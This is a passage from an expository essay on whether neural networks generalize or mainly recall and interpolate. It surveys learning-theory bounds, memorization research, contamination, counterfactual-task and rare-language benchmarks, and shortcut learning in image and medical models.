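| Ten times more from the same source | 0.1% | 20% | 3% | 23.1% |
| Same amount from broader sources | 1% | 5% | 3% | 9% |

More data of the same kind reduces only the source error, so if the divergence is large, the guarantee stays weak however much of it the developer adds. This is the formal basis of the deficit view, while that of the cost view is that broader data can reduce the divergence. In a version of the bound for several sources, Ben-David and colleagues measure the divergence between the target and a weighted mixture of the sources. A mixture can resemble the target more closely than any single source does. For example, book reviews and kitchenware reviews together may be a better guide to reviews of cookery books than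 either alone. The guarantee still requires that one rule work well on both the mixture and the target.

They also calculated when to ignore the source data. With values close to those in their experiments, once there are more than 3,130 labeled target examples, the bound is lowest for a learner that uses no source data, even if an infinite amount is available.

The bound is only an upper limit on error, so a high value does not prove that a system will fail. In the experiments, simple classifiers learned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product and then judged reviews of clothing. Training on more distant product types led to more errors on clothing, as the theory suggests. But for books and DVDs, the estimated distance was so large that the bound exceeded 50 percent, the error rate of random guessing.

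The problem is worse for large networks. A richer class of rules can only lower the best joint error, but it also contains more pairs of rules that might disagree on the target, so the divergence can only rise. If a network can represent almost any rule, and source and target cases are easy to tell apart, half the divergence is close to 1 and the bound allows any error. Supporters of the deficit view can use the formula to explain why more of the same data might not help, but it does not imply a lasting deficit.

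### Why capacity did not predict deep learning

Even within one distribution, the classical bounds are far too pessimistic for neural networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. With the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, the network labeled every training image correctly and mislabeled about 14 percent of the test images.

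At 32 bits per weight, specifying that network within its class takes about 53 million bits. To guarantee an error of at most 14 percent, the PAC formula requires around 260 million images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training.

One possible explanation was that training reaches only a small, simple part of this enormous class. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving each training image a random label. Although the labels now had no relation to the images, the network again fitted every training image. Its accuracy on test images was 9.8 percent, about what guessing would achieve. A larger network fitted 95 percent of a million random labels in 1,000 categories. Training took only a little longer than with the true labels.

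The network and the number of examples were the same in both runs on CIFAR-10, yet the test error was 14 percent in one and 90 percent in the other. A bound on test error that depends only on the class of networks and the amount of data must hold for both runs, so it cannot be below 90 percent for either. These results are consistent with the theorems, which, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, guarantee good generalization when the class is simple but don't imply that a learner with a complex class will generalize badly.

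Networks can also do well on new cases after fitting training labels that are wrong. Researchers call this benign overfitting, or benign interpolation (interpolation means fitting every training point exactly). The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training case, shows how this can happen. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, the rule reproduces every mistake on the training set. But each mistake affects only the new cases closest to it, and Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, notes that with unlimited data the rule's error stays below 10 percent.

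He also describes a smoother version that averages several neighbours, with weights that grow without limit as a new case approaches a training point. Given 50 noisy points scattered around a straight line, it draws a curve that stays near the line and has a narrow spike at each point. The curve passes through every point, but a new case rarely lands on a spike.

### Compression as an explanation

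Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory can explain all this if it is applied to the rule a network learned instead of all the rules it could have learned. He gets benign overfitting from a polynomial with terms up to x^150 and a penalty that increases with the power. The fitted curve uses low powers when they are enough, and high ones only when they are needed to fit noise. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, because it makes some solutions less likely without excluding any.

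The bound he uses is a relative of the weighted PAC formula. For classification it is approximately

error on new cases ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

K is the length in bits of a compressed description of the trained network, so a researcher can find it by compressing the network and measuring the file size. A network that has learned a pattern may compress a great deal, but one that has fitted random labels contains tens of thousands of arbitrary facts and won't compress much, so its bound is weak, as it should be. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from a single network to a distribution over similar networks, which can reduce the number of bits further.

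These bounds can be informative. Wilson cites one showing, with 95 percent confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10. He also reports that, after training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than smaller networks do, which would help explain why adding weights often improves results.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, went further and gave an explanation that does not depend on the training method. They considered a network chosen at random from all those of width W and depth D that fit the data. They proved that if a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can also explain the data, the randomly chosen network has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and some constants. This is because the small network corresponds to a huge number of large ones that behave almost identically, and these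 outnumber the large networks that fit the data but generalize badly. The result still holds when some labels are corrupted, although the error grows with their number.

This partly answers Sutton, who objected that nothing in gradient descent favours solutions that carry over to new cases. The network's structure can favour such solutions even if the training method does not. However, Madhow and Wang draw their test cases from the same distribution as the training data, and Sutton's worry also covers cases from outside it.

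Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied with explanations that appeal to simplicity. They know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual rule to generalization without a further assumption about the data. A rule's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it, since a rule that is short in one code can be long in another. A compression bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible, and the theory gives no reason to expect that in advance.

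Both positions are sound. Once a researcher has a small file, the bound is a valid guarantee for that network on that distribution. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that mathematics alone cannot explain why real data lead to small files. The explanation must also draw on facts about the world or about how people collect data. The main consequence for the dispute about data is that the number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how many examples it needs.

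### Why memorizing can be necessary

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) showed that for some kinds of data, a learner has to memorize to generalize well. Feldman defines memorization as the difference between two probabilities, the probability that a model trained with an example gives it its training label and the probability that a model trained without the example does. If the difference is large, the model has memorized the label, because the rest of the data was not enough to predict it.

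Many collections have a long tail of rare types. A set of bird photographs may contain thousands of robins and one picture of an unusual species seen from below. That picture could be an outlier that will never recur, or it could be the only example of a type that makes up one in 50,000 photographs. A learner can't tell which from one picture, so the best policy is to memorize it either way, because memorizing an outlier does little harm, while ignoring a rare type means misclassifying later photographs of it.

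Feldman calculated how much a learner's error increases if it doesn't memorize. He took 50,000 types, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, and drew 50,000 examples. About 17 percent of the examples were the only one of their type. Failing to fit one of these adds about 0.47/50,000 to the learner's expected error. With ten equally common labels, a guess would be right a tenth of the time, so not memorizing adds about 7 percentage points of error. The best possible error in this setting is about 15 percent.

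Training methods that protect privacy provide some evidence, because they limit how much a model can depend on any one example. Feldman cites a model that recognized house numbers with 82.7 percent accuracy under such a method and 92.8 percent without it. These methods also add noise to training, so limiting memorization may not explain the whole difference. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and text support the theory, but questions how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

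Feldman's result gives another reason a learner might need a lot of data. If nobody could predict the label of one rare type from the others, even an ideal learner would need an example of each. In that case the need for data comes from the task and doesn't show that the learner is defective. People may still do better if they can work out the labels of some rare types from general knowledge, which Feldman's model assumes is impossible.

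Memorizing the picture of the unusual bird helps only with later birds of that species. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) showed that memorized items can also help with new combinations. Its mathematical model is much like a pile of shopping receipts that list the items bought but give only the total price. A learner who knows the prices of bread and milk from many receipts can work out the price of saffron from a single receipt for bread, milk and saffron, and the price of truffles from another. The learner can then price a basket of saffron and truffles, although no customer has ever bought them together. The proof relies on most receipts containing no more than one rare item, and the error grows with the number of rare items in the basket and the noise in the totals.

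They tested the idea on networks that added up the values of three images. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten unfamiliar characters, each with its own value, appeared exactly once in training. The test images combined two of these characters. Networks that processed each image separately before adding had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. When a strong penalty on large weights prevented memorization, their losses rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer had a loss of about 23 with or without the penalty.

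So memorizing rare items helped networks on cases outside the training distribution, if the network could break those cases into parts. Zhou and colleagues proved their theorem only for sums, and they used small networks. Memorizing can also do harm, for instance when a rare item is mislabeled. But extensive memorization alone does not show that a model can't handle new cases.

### How far a prior reaches

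Defending the deficit view requires explaining why the same learner would both need vast data and fail outside it. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Exactness at Inference*. ReLU networks, a common type, represent a curve by joining straight pieces. They need many short pieces to follow the curve closely, and they need data to determine where to put the joints. When the researchers trained small networks on y = x² between −3 and 3, increasing the training points from 5 to 150 reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of usable joints rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved where the joints were.

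Beyond the last training point, such a network continues its last straight piece forever. At x = 3 the curve has a height of 9 and a slope of 6, so at x = 10 the network will predict about 51, but the right answer is 100. More training points between −3 and 3 would hardly change this prediction. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data.

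Mitra's averaging algorithm has a similar combination of weaknesses. It predicts a constant outside the range of its data, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of independent dimensions in the inputs. Mitra estimates that 90 percent accuracy takes about a million examples with ten dimensions, and the same formula gives 100 billion with twenty. He suggests that large networks may work in much the same way, and that animal brains learn from modest amounts of data because their circuits have built-in structure.

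These are clear cases of the common cause that the deficit view requires, but the learners in them work directly on raw inputs. A deep network also learns how to represent its inputs, and inputs that are far apart in raw form can be close together in the representation. Wilson gives the example of estimating the angle of a face. A method that compares pixels needs photographs taken at nearby angles, while a network that has learned a suitable representation can recognize a rotation of 60 degrees after seeing only faces at distant angles. Rocha and colleagues allow for successes like this when the network's structure matches the problem, and their review includes a proof that ReLU networks can extrapolate straight lines if the training data are varied enough.

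We cannot determine from theory alone which of these examples a language model resembles when it meets an unfamiliar bug or a new kind of legal dispute, because that depends on whether the regularities it learned in training still hold. Ben-David and colleagues had the same problem with the best joint error, which they could not estimate from source data without labeled cases from the target. The only way to find out where a network's prior still helps is therefore to test the network on cases of the new kind.

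## Telling generalization from recall and interpolation

Critics of deep learning often say that networks only interpolate, meaning that they answer a new case by blending nearby training cases. If so, a high score on new cases might only show that the training data included similar ones. Researchers use "interpolation" in several senses, and the criticism is much stronger in some than in others.

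### What "interpolation" can mean

In one sense, interpolation means fitting every training point exactly, as in "benign interpolation". An exact fit doesn't show how well a model will handle new cases, as Zhang and colleagues demonstrated with networks that fit random labels.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation geometrically. A new case counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, meaning it is a weighted average of training cases, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The hull of three points on a sheet of paper is the triangle between them. An average of photographs looks like several pictures laid over one another, and a new photograph almost never matches such an average exactly.

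They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point will almost certainly fall inside the convex hull of the training points if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost certainly outside it if there are fewer. With 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 10^459 points.

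Real images don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured how many test images fall inside the hull, using the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes for each image. With 10 of these numbers, at least 90 percent of the test images were inside. With 30, the share was 14 percent for handwritten digits, zero for CIFAR-10, and 1 percent for ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs.

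In this sense the criticism is false, because networks accurately label such images, nearly all of which are outside the hull. But success outside the hull is weak evidence of generalization. Two photographs of a sleeping cat taken a second apart differ slightly in thousands of pixels, so the second will usually be outside the hull even if the first was in the training data.

Chollet prefers a third sense, interpolation on a learned manifold. A manifold is a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, photographs of a clock taken through the day form a closed curve, because only the time changes. A network that has learned to straighten this curve can place 3:20 between 3:10 and 3:30, although averaging the two photographs would show both sets of hands. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks Balestriero and Chollet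 are probably both right. Most of a network's predictions are outside the convex hull but close to the manifold, and networks probably do badly beyond it.

Whether a new case lies between training examples also depends on how the data are written. Freeborn describes an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Marcus trained a small network on even numbers to return whatever number it received. It worked for other even numbers nearby but failed for odd ones. On the number line, 7 is between 6 and 8, but in binary every even number ends in 0, so the network was never trained on a number ending in 1, as all odd numbers do.

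In the manifold sense of interpolation, the deficit view is a serious claim that networks will fail on cases the training data do not cover. But nobody knows the shape of the manifold for legal arguments or software bugs, so a critic could dismiss any success by saying the case must have been on the manifold. Testing the claim requires an independent measure of how far a case is from the training data. Researchers have measured this distance by how unusual a task's rules are, how often a concept appears in the training data, and how similar the closest training examples are.

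### Whether brains interpolate too

Interpolation may not be a weakness in a learner if brains do it too. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains and networks both adjust a huge number of connections to fit densely sampled experience, without working out the rules behind it.

In one experiment, a network with about 180,000 weights was trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points within that range as well as the true formula did, but failed outside it. A second curve was a sine wave only between −5 and 5 and varied arbitrarily beyond. Someone who inferred the formula from the middle section would be wrong everywhere else. The same network, retrained on 30,000 points from −15 to 15, predicted new points well across the whole range. If the world is more like the second curve, sampling it widely is better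 than looking for a simple rule.

Hasson and colleagues' main real-world example is face recognition. The network FaceNet learned from 200 million images of 8 million people and can recognize people who were not in its training data. A person knows roughly 5,000 faces, and people who grew up seeing mostly Western faces tend to be worse at telling East Asian faces apart. Hasson and colleagues take this as a sign that people, too, perform well only where they have sampled densely. They expect FaceNet to have the same weakness if trained only on Western faces.

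At the end of their paper, Hasson and colleagues concede that people can also look for general rules and extend them to qualitatively new situations, and that networks "fail miserably" when they have to extrapolate across contexts. The best reply to them builds on this concession. Direct fitting may explain how people see and speak, but the deficit view is mostly about work such as mathematics and programming. Hasson and colleagues respond that the brain has only fitted connections from which such reasoning could arise. This suggests that a network could acquire it in principle, but not that more data of the present kind would be enough.

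Conklin (2025) makes a related objection to dense sampling in *Information Structure in Mappings*. He argues that adding data makes a model less likely to encounter something new, which reduces how much it needs to generalize without making it better at generalizing. He also points out that no dataset can contain every sentence, since there are infinitely many. But language models handle new sentences all the time, so this alone doesn't show that they generalize poorly. It also matters how different the new sentences are from those in the training data.

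### How contamination inflates scores

The simplest explanation for a high score is that the test was in the training data. This is called contamination, and it inflates scores because a model can remember an answer it could not work out. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of new problems. If 20 percent of the test problems were in its training data and it remembers all their answers, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68 percent.

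*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a study in which some models' accuracy was up to 8 percent lower on newly written school mathematics problems than on a well-known set of the same kind. Another study it cites found that reordering the options in a multiple-choice test reduced accuracy by up to 13 percent.

Writing new test questions keeps exact copies out of the training data, but a model may still have trained on many questions of the same type. Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a test. Some people suspect they have done this for ARC, a set of puzzles based on Chollet's definition of intelligence. Researchers therefore need tests that change more than the wording of the questions.

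### Changing the rules of a familiar task

An experimenter can change the rules of a task but keep the reasoning the same. A person who understands carrying can add in base 9, where 8 + 1 is written as 10, because the method is the same as in base 10. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 such pairs of tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They also checked that the model had understood the changed rule by asking much easier questions, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (20).

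The table gives results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which they told to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, changed | Understood the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
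| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal set-up | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

Guessing would score 50 percent on the chess task. GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Performance depended on how common the rule was, as the deficit view predicts.

But GPT-4 did more than look up answers. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4 percent. There are 5,184 pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, far too many for 16 examples to cover, so the model must have been able to apply a method to new sums. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

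A drop in accuracy under changed rules does not by itself prove recall. The changed task may be harder. Sums have more digits on average in base 9, and a musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may have to remember it in the usual key and then transpose it. A model may also have a general method but make more mistakes with unfamiliar material. If a sum takes ten steps, lowering the success rate of each step from 99 to 91 percent lowers the share of correct answers from 90 to 39 percent, which is about what GPT-4 scored in base 9. People in a hurry might also do worse under changed rules, but Wu and colleagues did not test them.

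Success on a changed task can also be misleading, because the changed rules may appear in the training data. When Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on altered guitar tunings, it did best on a common one in which one string is lowered to D.

A better-controlled test keeps the rules fixed and changes only how probable the answer's text is. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would be less accurate when the right answer is an improbable string, even on deterministic tasks, because they are trained to predict likely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) on o1, an OpenAI model trained with RL to reason before answering. One task was to decode a cipher by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The steps are the same for every message, yet o1's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for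 the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable.

This is good evidence that expectations about text affect the model's reasoning, but poor evidence of pure recall, because the model could not have guessed 47 percent of improbable messages without decoding them. Unusual rules had also become less of a problem. When asked to form acronyms from the second letter of each word, o1 scored 99.9 percent, compared with 100 percent for first letters, though it used far more tokens. But when McCoy and colleagues made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

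Models from 2025 had similar weaknesses. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when the premises of problems contradicted known facts, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 64.2 to 36 percent. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test in which models counted the pieces in pictures of the chess starting position with one piece removed or replaced. The reasoning models all scored above 26 percent, and the others scored below 10 percent. The models may have answered from memory of the normal set-up, but poor perception of small shapes could also explain some of the errors.

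### Rare programming languages in 2026

Sharma and Chopra tested leading models on 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2 percent in any of five rare languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has about 685,000 projects labeled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. The models received full documentation, and three worked examples improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

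These results depended on the working conditions, although they seem to favour the deficit view strongly. In Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, models worked as agents that could edit files, test their programs any number of times and reuse their earlier code. With this setup, GPT-5.4's results on the same Brainfuck problems changed completely.

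| What GPT-5.4 could use | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2.5% |
| Documentation and three worked examples | 2.5% |
| Up to five attempts, with error messages | 6.2% |
| Unlimited test runs, but writing Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| Unlimited test runs, and free to write programs that produce Brainfuck | 98.8% |

In the last condition the model usually wrote a Python program that output a Brainfuck program, though nobody had suggested this. The result favours the cost view, at least for languages with full documentation and an interpreter that reports errors, because the Python program could work only if it represented Brainfuck's rules correctly. A supporter of the deficit view could say that the model avoided the unfamiliar language by turning each problem into a familiar one, but an experienced human programmer might well do the same.

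It also shows that models with similar scores on familiar work can score very differently on unfamiliar work. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test based on real Python projects, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.6 percent and Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8 percent. Across four rare programming languages, Opus averaged 86.9 percent and Kimi 11.3 percent. A written description of the successful strategy did not raise the score of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with or without it. Sonnet solved 64 when it had ready-made Python tools for building programs.

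Some unfamiliar tasks remain hard even when a model can run code. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 chess problems that require working out which moves could have led to a position. With two attempts at each problem, the model failed 22 of 24 times without tools and 18 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope suspects that the training data contain few worked explanations of such problems. That may be right, but the problems could also be hard for other reasons, and the test has no equally difficult familiar problems for comparison.

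### Relating accuracy to how often a concept appears

Researchers can also count how often something appears in the training data and compare the count with models' accuracy on it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this for 4,029 concepts, 34 models and five training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images each. Many of the models were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions from the web and can then label images without further training.

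Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples was multiplied by ten:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples of the concept)

If b were 10 percentage points, raising accuracy from 50 to 80 percent would take 1,000 times as many examples. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for similarity between test and training images, so near copies do not explain it.

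This favours the deficit view in one respect, because knowledge of common concepts did not make rare ones learnable from few examples. But the result is a correlation, and rare concepts may be harder to recognize for other reasons. For example, a specific type of aircraft is both rarer than a dog and easier to confuse with something else. The curve is not evidence of recall either, since a model that has seen a million dogs still has to recognize a new one.

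Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on images containing groups of objects that never appeared together in the training data. They could accurately predict CLIP's performance on these images from how often each object appeared separately in that data, which means that CLIP had learned the objects well enough to recognize them in new combinations.

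This favours the view that a model can need more data without generalizing worse, because covering the parts takes far less data than covering every combination. A thousand objects form 499,500 pairs, and a training set would not need to include them all. However, the test involved matching images with captions, which a model can often do by recognizing the objects present. It may not need to know how they are related, such as whether the dog is chasing the man or the man is chasing the dog.

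### Removing the closest training data

The most direct way to tell generalization from recall and interpolation is to remove training examples that resemble the test examples and train a new model without them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2024) did this to study CLIP's robustness, its ability to recognize objects in sketches and other unusual images. Networks trained on ImageNet do poorly on these images, but CLIP's training data come from the web and may include many similar ones.

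The researchers removed web images that were closer to the test images than ImageNet's own training images were, then retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall. Close matches therefore could not explain most of CLIP's success, which favours the cost view. The researchers also found a set of 100 million images, a quarter of the original collection, that was enough to match the original performance on these tests.

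Removing the closest sketches still leaves many other sketches, along with paintings and cartoons. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and other colleagues separated natural photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. CLIP models trained only on the photographs performed much worse on renditions than models whose training included renditions. The researchers concluded that web-scale training had created an illusion of OOD generalization.

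The follow-up favours the deficit view, but the two results are compatible. CLIP needed other images in the same broad style as the test images, but not near copies of them. We would expect this if it interpolates along a manifold that covers many styles. Each experiment measures the effect of removing a particular kind of data, so neither shows whether a deficit would persist with more varied data.

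A removal experiment needs a comparison model trained on a random selection of the same size, because a smaller training set may reduce accuracy whatever it contains. It also needs a suitable measure of similarity, since two images that differ in almost every pixel may be close for the network. The problem is worse for text, where two proofs may share an idea but no wording. Retraining a leading language model would be extremely expensive, and outsiders can't remove anything from training data that the developer hasn't published.

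## Checking whether a network has learned a shortcut

Even when a test contains no near copies of the training data, a network may do well on it by using a shortcut rather than the skill the test was designed to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that classify cows correctly in pastures but fail when the cow is on a beach. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network can get most of them right by detecting grass. The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, an association that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

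Shortcuts support the deficit view if they come from the need for vast amounts of data. But if they come from data with too little variety, a developer can avoid many of them by collecting different data.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels using two features, the animal's shape and the background. In the training photographs, a rule based on shape is right 90 percent of the time, because some animals are partly hidden, and a rule based on the background is right 95 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, combining the two features is no more accurate than using the background alone, because the background is more likely to be right whenever they disagree.

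Suppose someone uses the network in a region where the correlation reverses and the background agrees with the label only 5 percent of the time. The background rule is 5 percent accurate there, while the shape rule is still 90 percent accurate.

Adding photographs of the original kind makes the mistake more certain. With 100 photographs, there is about a 7 percent chance that shape happens to look more reliable than the background, in which case the learner picks the right rule by luck. With 1,000 photographs the chance is below one in 10,000. (In the domain adaptation bound, too, more data from the same source reduces only the source error.)

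Photographs from a second region, where the background agrees with the label 55 percent of the time, have the opposite effect.

| Training data | Background agrees | Shape agrees | Best rule follows | Accuracy where the correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95% | 90% | Background | 5% |
| Ten times more of the same kind | 95% | 90% | Background | 5% |
| Equal numbers from both regions | 75% | 90% | Shape | 90% |

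The second region can supply less than half of the data. If its share is s, the background agrees with the label in 95 − 40s percent of all photographs, which is below 90 percent once s is more than an eighth. The remedy can still fail if the network can tell which region a photograph comes from, because it could then rely on the background in one region and shape in the other.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a real version of this example by training networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. They changed a quarter of the labels at random, so shape agreed with the label only 75 percent of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green, so that colour agreed with the label 80 percent of the time in one training set and 90 percent in another. An ordinary network scored 87.4 percent in training but 17.1 percent on a test set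 where colour agreed only 10 percent of the time. A network given the digits in grey scored about 73 percent in both training and testing.

### Why training favours easy features

In these examples the shortcut was the best predictor in the training data. Networks may also prefer a simple feature to a better predictor. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed this with artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary needed fewer straight pieces to separate the two classes. One feature needed a single straight piece but predicted the label correctly only 95 percent of the time. The others predicted the label perfectly, but their values alternated between the classes in seven bands.

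Networks trained on the harder features alone reached 100 percent on new cases, so the training set was large enough to learn those features. Networks trained with the easy feature as well scored about 95 percent. Shuffling the easy feature among the test cases, which broke its link with the label, lowered their accuracy to 50 percent, the level of guessing. Shuffling the harder features made no difference. Their accuracy on the training set was above 98 percent, so they had apparently memorized most of the training cases where the easy feature was wrong instead of learning a rule that covered every case.

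Gradient descent makes shortcuts likely because it changes the weights most where a change reduces the error fastest. An easy feature starts to reduce the error almost at once, so by the time the network could begin to use a harder one, most training examples have little error left to correct. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual loss function for classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

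The effect also appeared with real images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 on a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4 percent accuracy using the photographs alone.

Wilson and others credit this same simplicity bias with good performance on in-distribution cases. It helps when the simple feature is the true one. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can harm performance on groups whose examples are more complex for the model, even when the data are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut. However, Shah and colleagues designed their datasets to separate easy features from hard ones, and they only conjecture that the bias is as extreme in ordinary data.

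### When several rules fit equally well

Training data can also fit more than one rule. In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller. A network could therefore classify them equally well by shape, size or position. A standard network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

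D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on in-distribution cases. They trained 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. On ordinary test images the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7 percent, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, over 20 times larger. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

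The same thing happened in practical applications. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera not in the training data than on the standard test. Copies of the language model BERT, trained further to work out whom a pronoun refers to, all scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent but differed in how much they relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs.

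This supports Sutton's complaint that gradient descent doesn't favour solutions that carry over to new situations. It also shows that two networks can need the same amount of data and get the same test scores but generalize differently to unfamiliar cases, so sample efficiency can't fully explain how well a network generalizes.

Pretraining on much more data helped only partly. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on the JFT-300M image collection. On images with very low contrast, average accuracy was 46.2 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for the smaller network. But the copies, which all shared the same pretraining, still varied about 20 times as much on these images as on ordinary ones.

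### How researchers detect shortcuts

A cue-conflict test uses images in which two features point to different answers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used 1,280 such images, including a cat with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape rather than the texture 95.9 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network, chose the shape 22.1 percent of the time, and three other networks did so between 17 and 43 percent of the time.

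These images have no correct answer, and the researchers told participants this. The test shows which feature a network relies on, but calling that feature a shortcut requires further evidence that relying on it fails elsewhere. There is some evidence of this, because the same networks were much worse than people at recognizing silhouettes and line drawings, which have almost no texture. Unfamiliar image styles could explain part of that difference, so the researchers added the cue-conflict test.

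A more practical check for medical systems is to test them at hospitals that supplied no training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied the methods of several published systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training data combined 408 positive images, gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on new images from the same collections, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

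DeGrave and colleagues then checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had just as large a drop. So did networks tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so the drop was not due to infections that don't show on an X-ray. Networks trained on the Spanish images did badly on the American and online collections, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

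To find out what the networks were using, the researchers changed one feature at a time. X-rays usually carry a small letter marking the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the collections. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two collections were positioned differently.

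This kind of intervention is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, because it identifies the feature responsible. It can also reveal shortcuts that testing at a new hospital would miss. The networks could recognize a patient's sex and position in both datasets, so if either is related to the diagnosis at both sites, the shortcut will keep working. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They partly inferred this, since they didn't measure how much of the performance at the new hospitals came from shortcuts.

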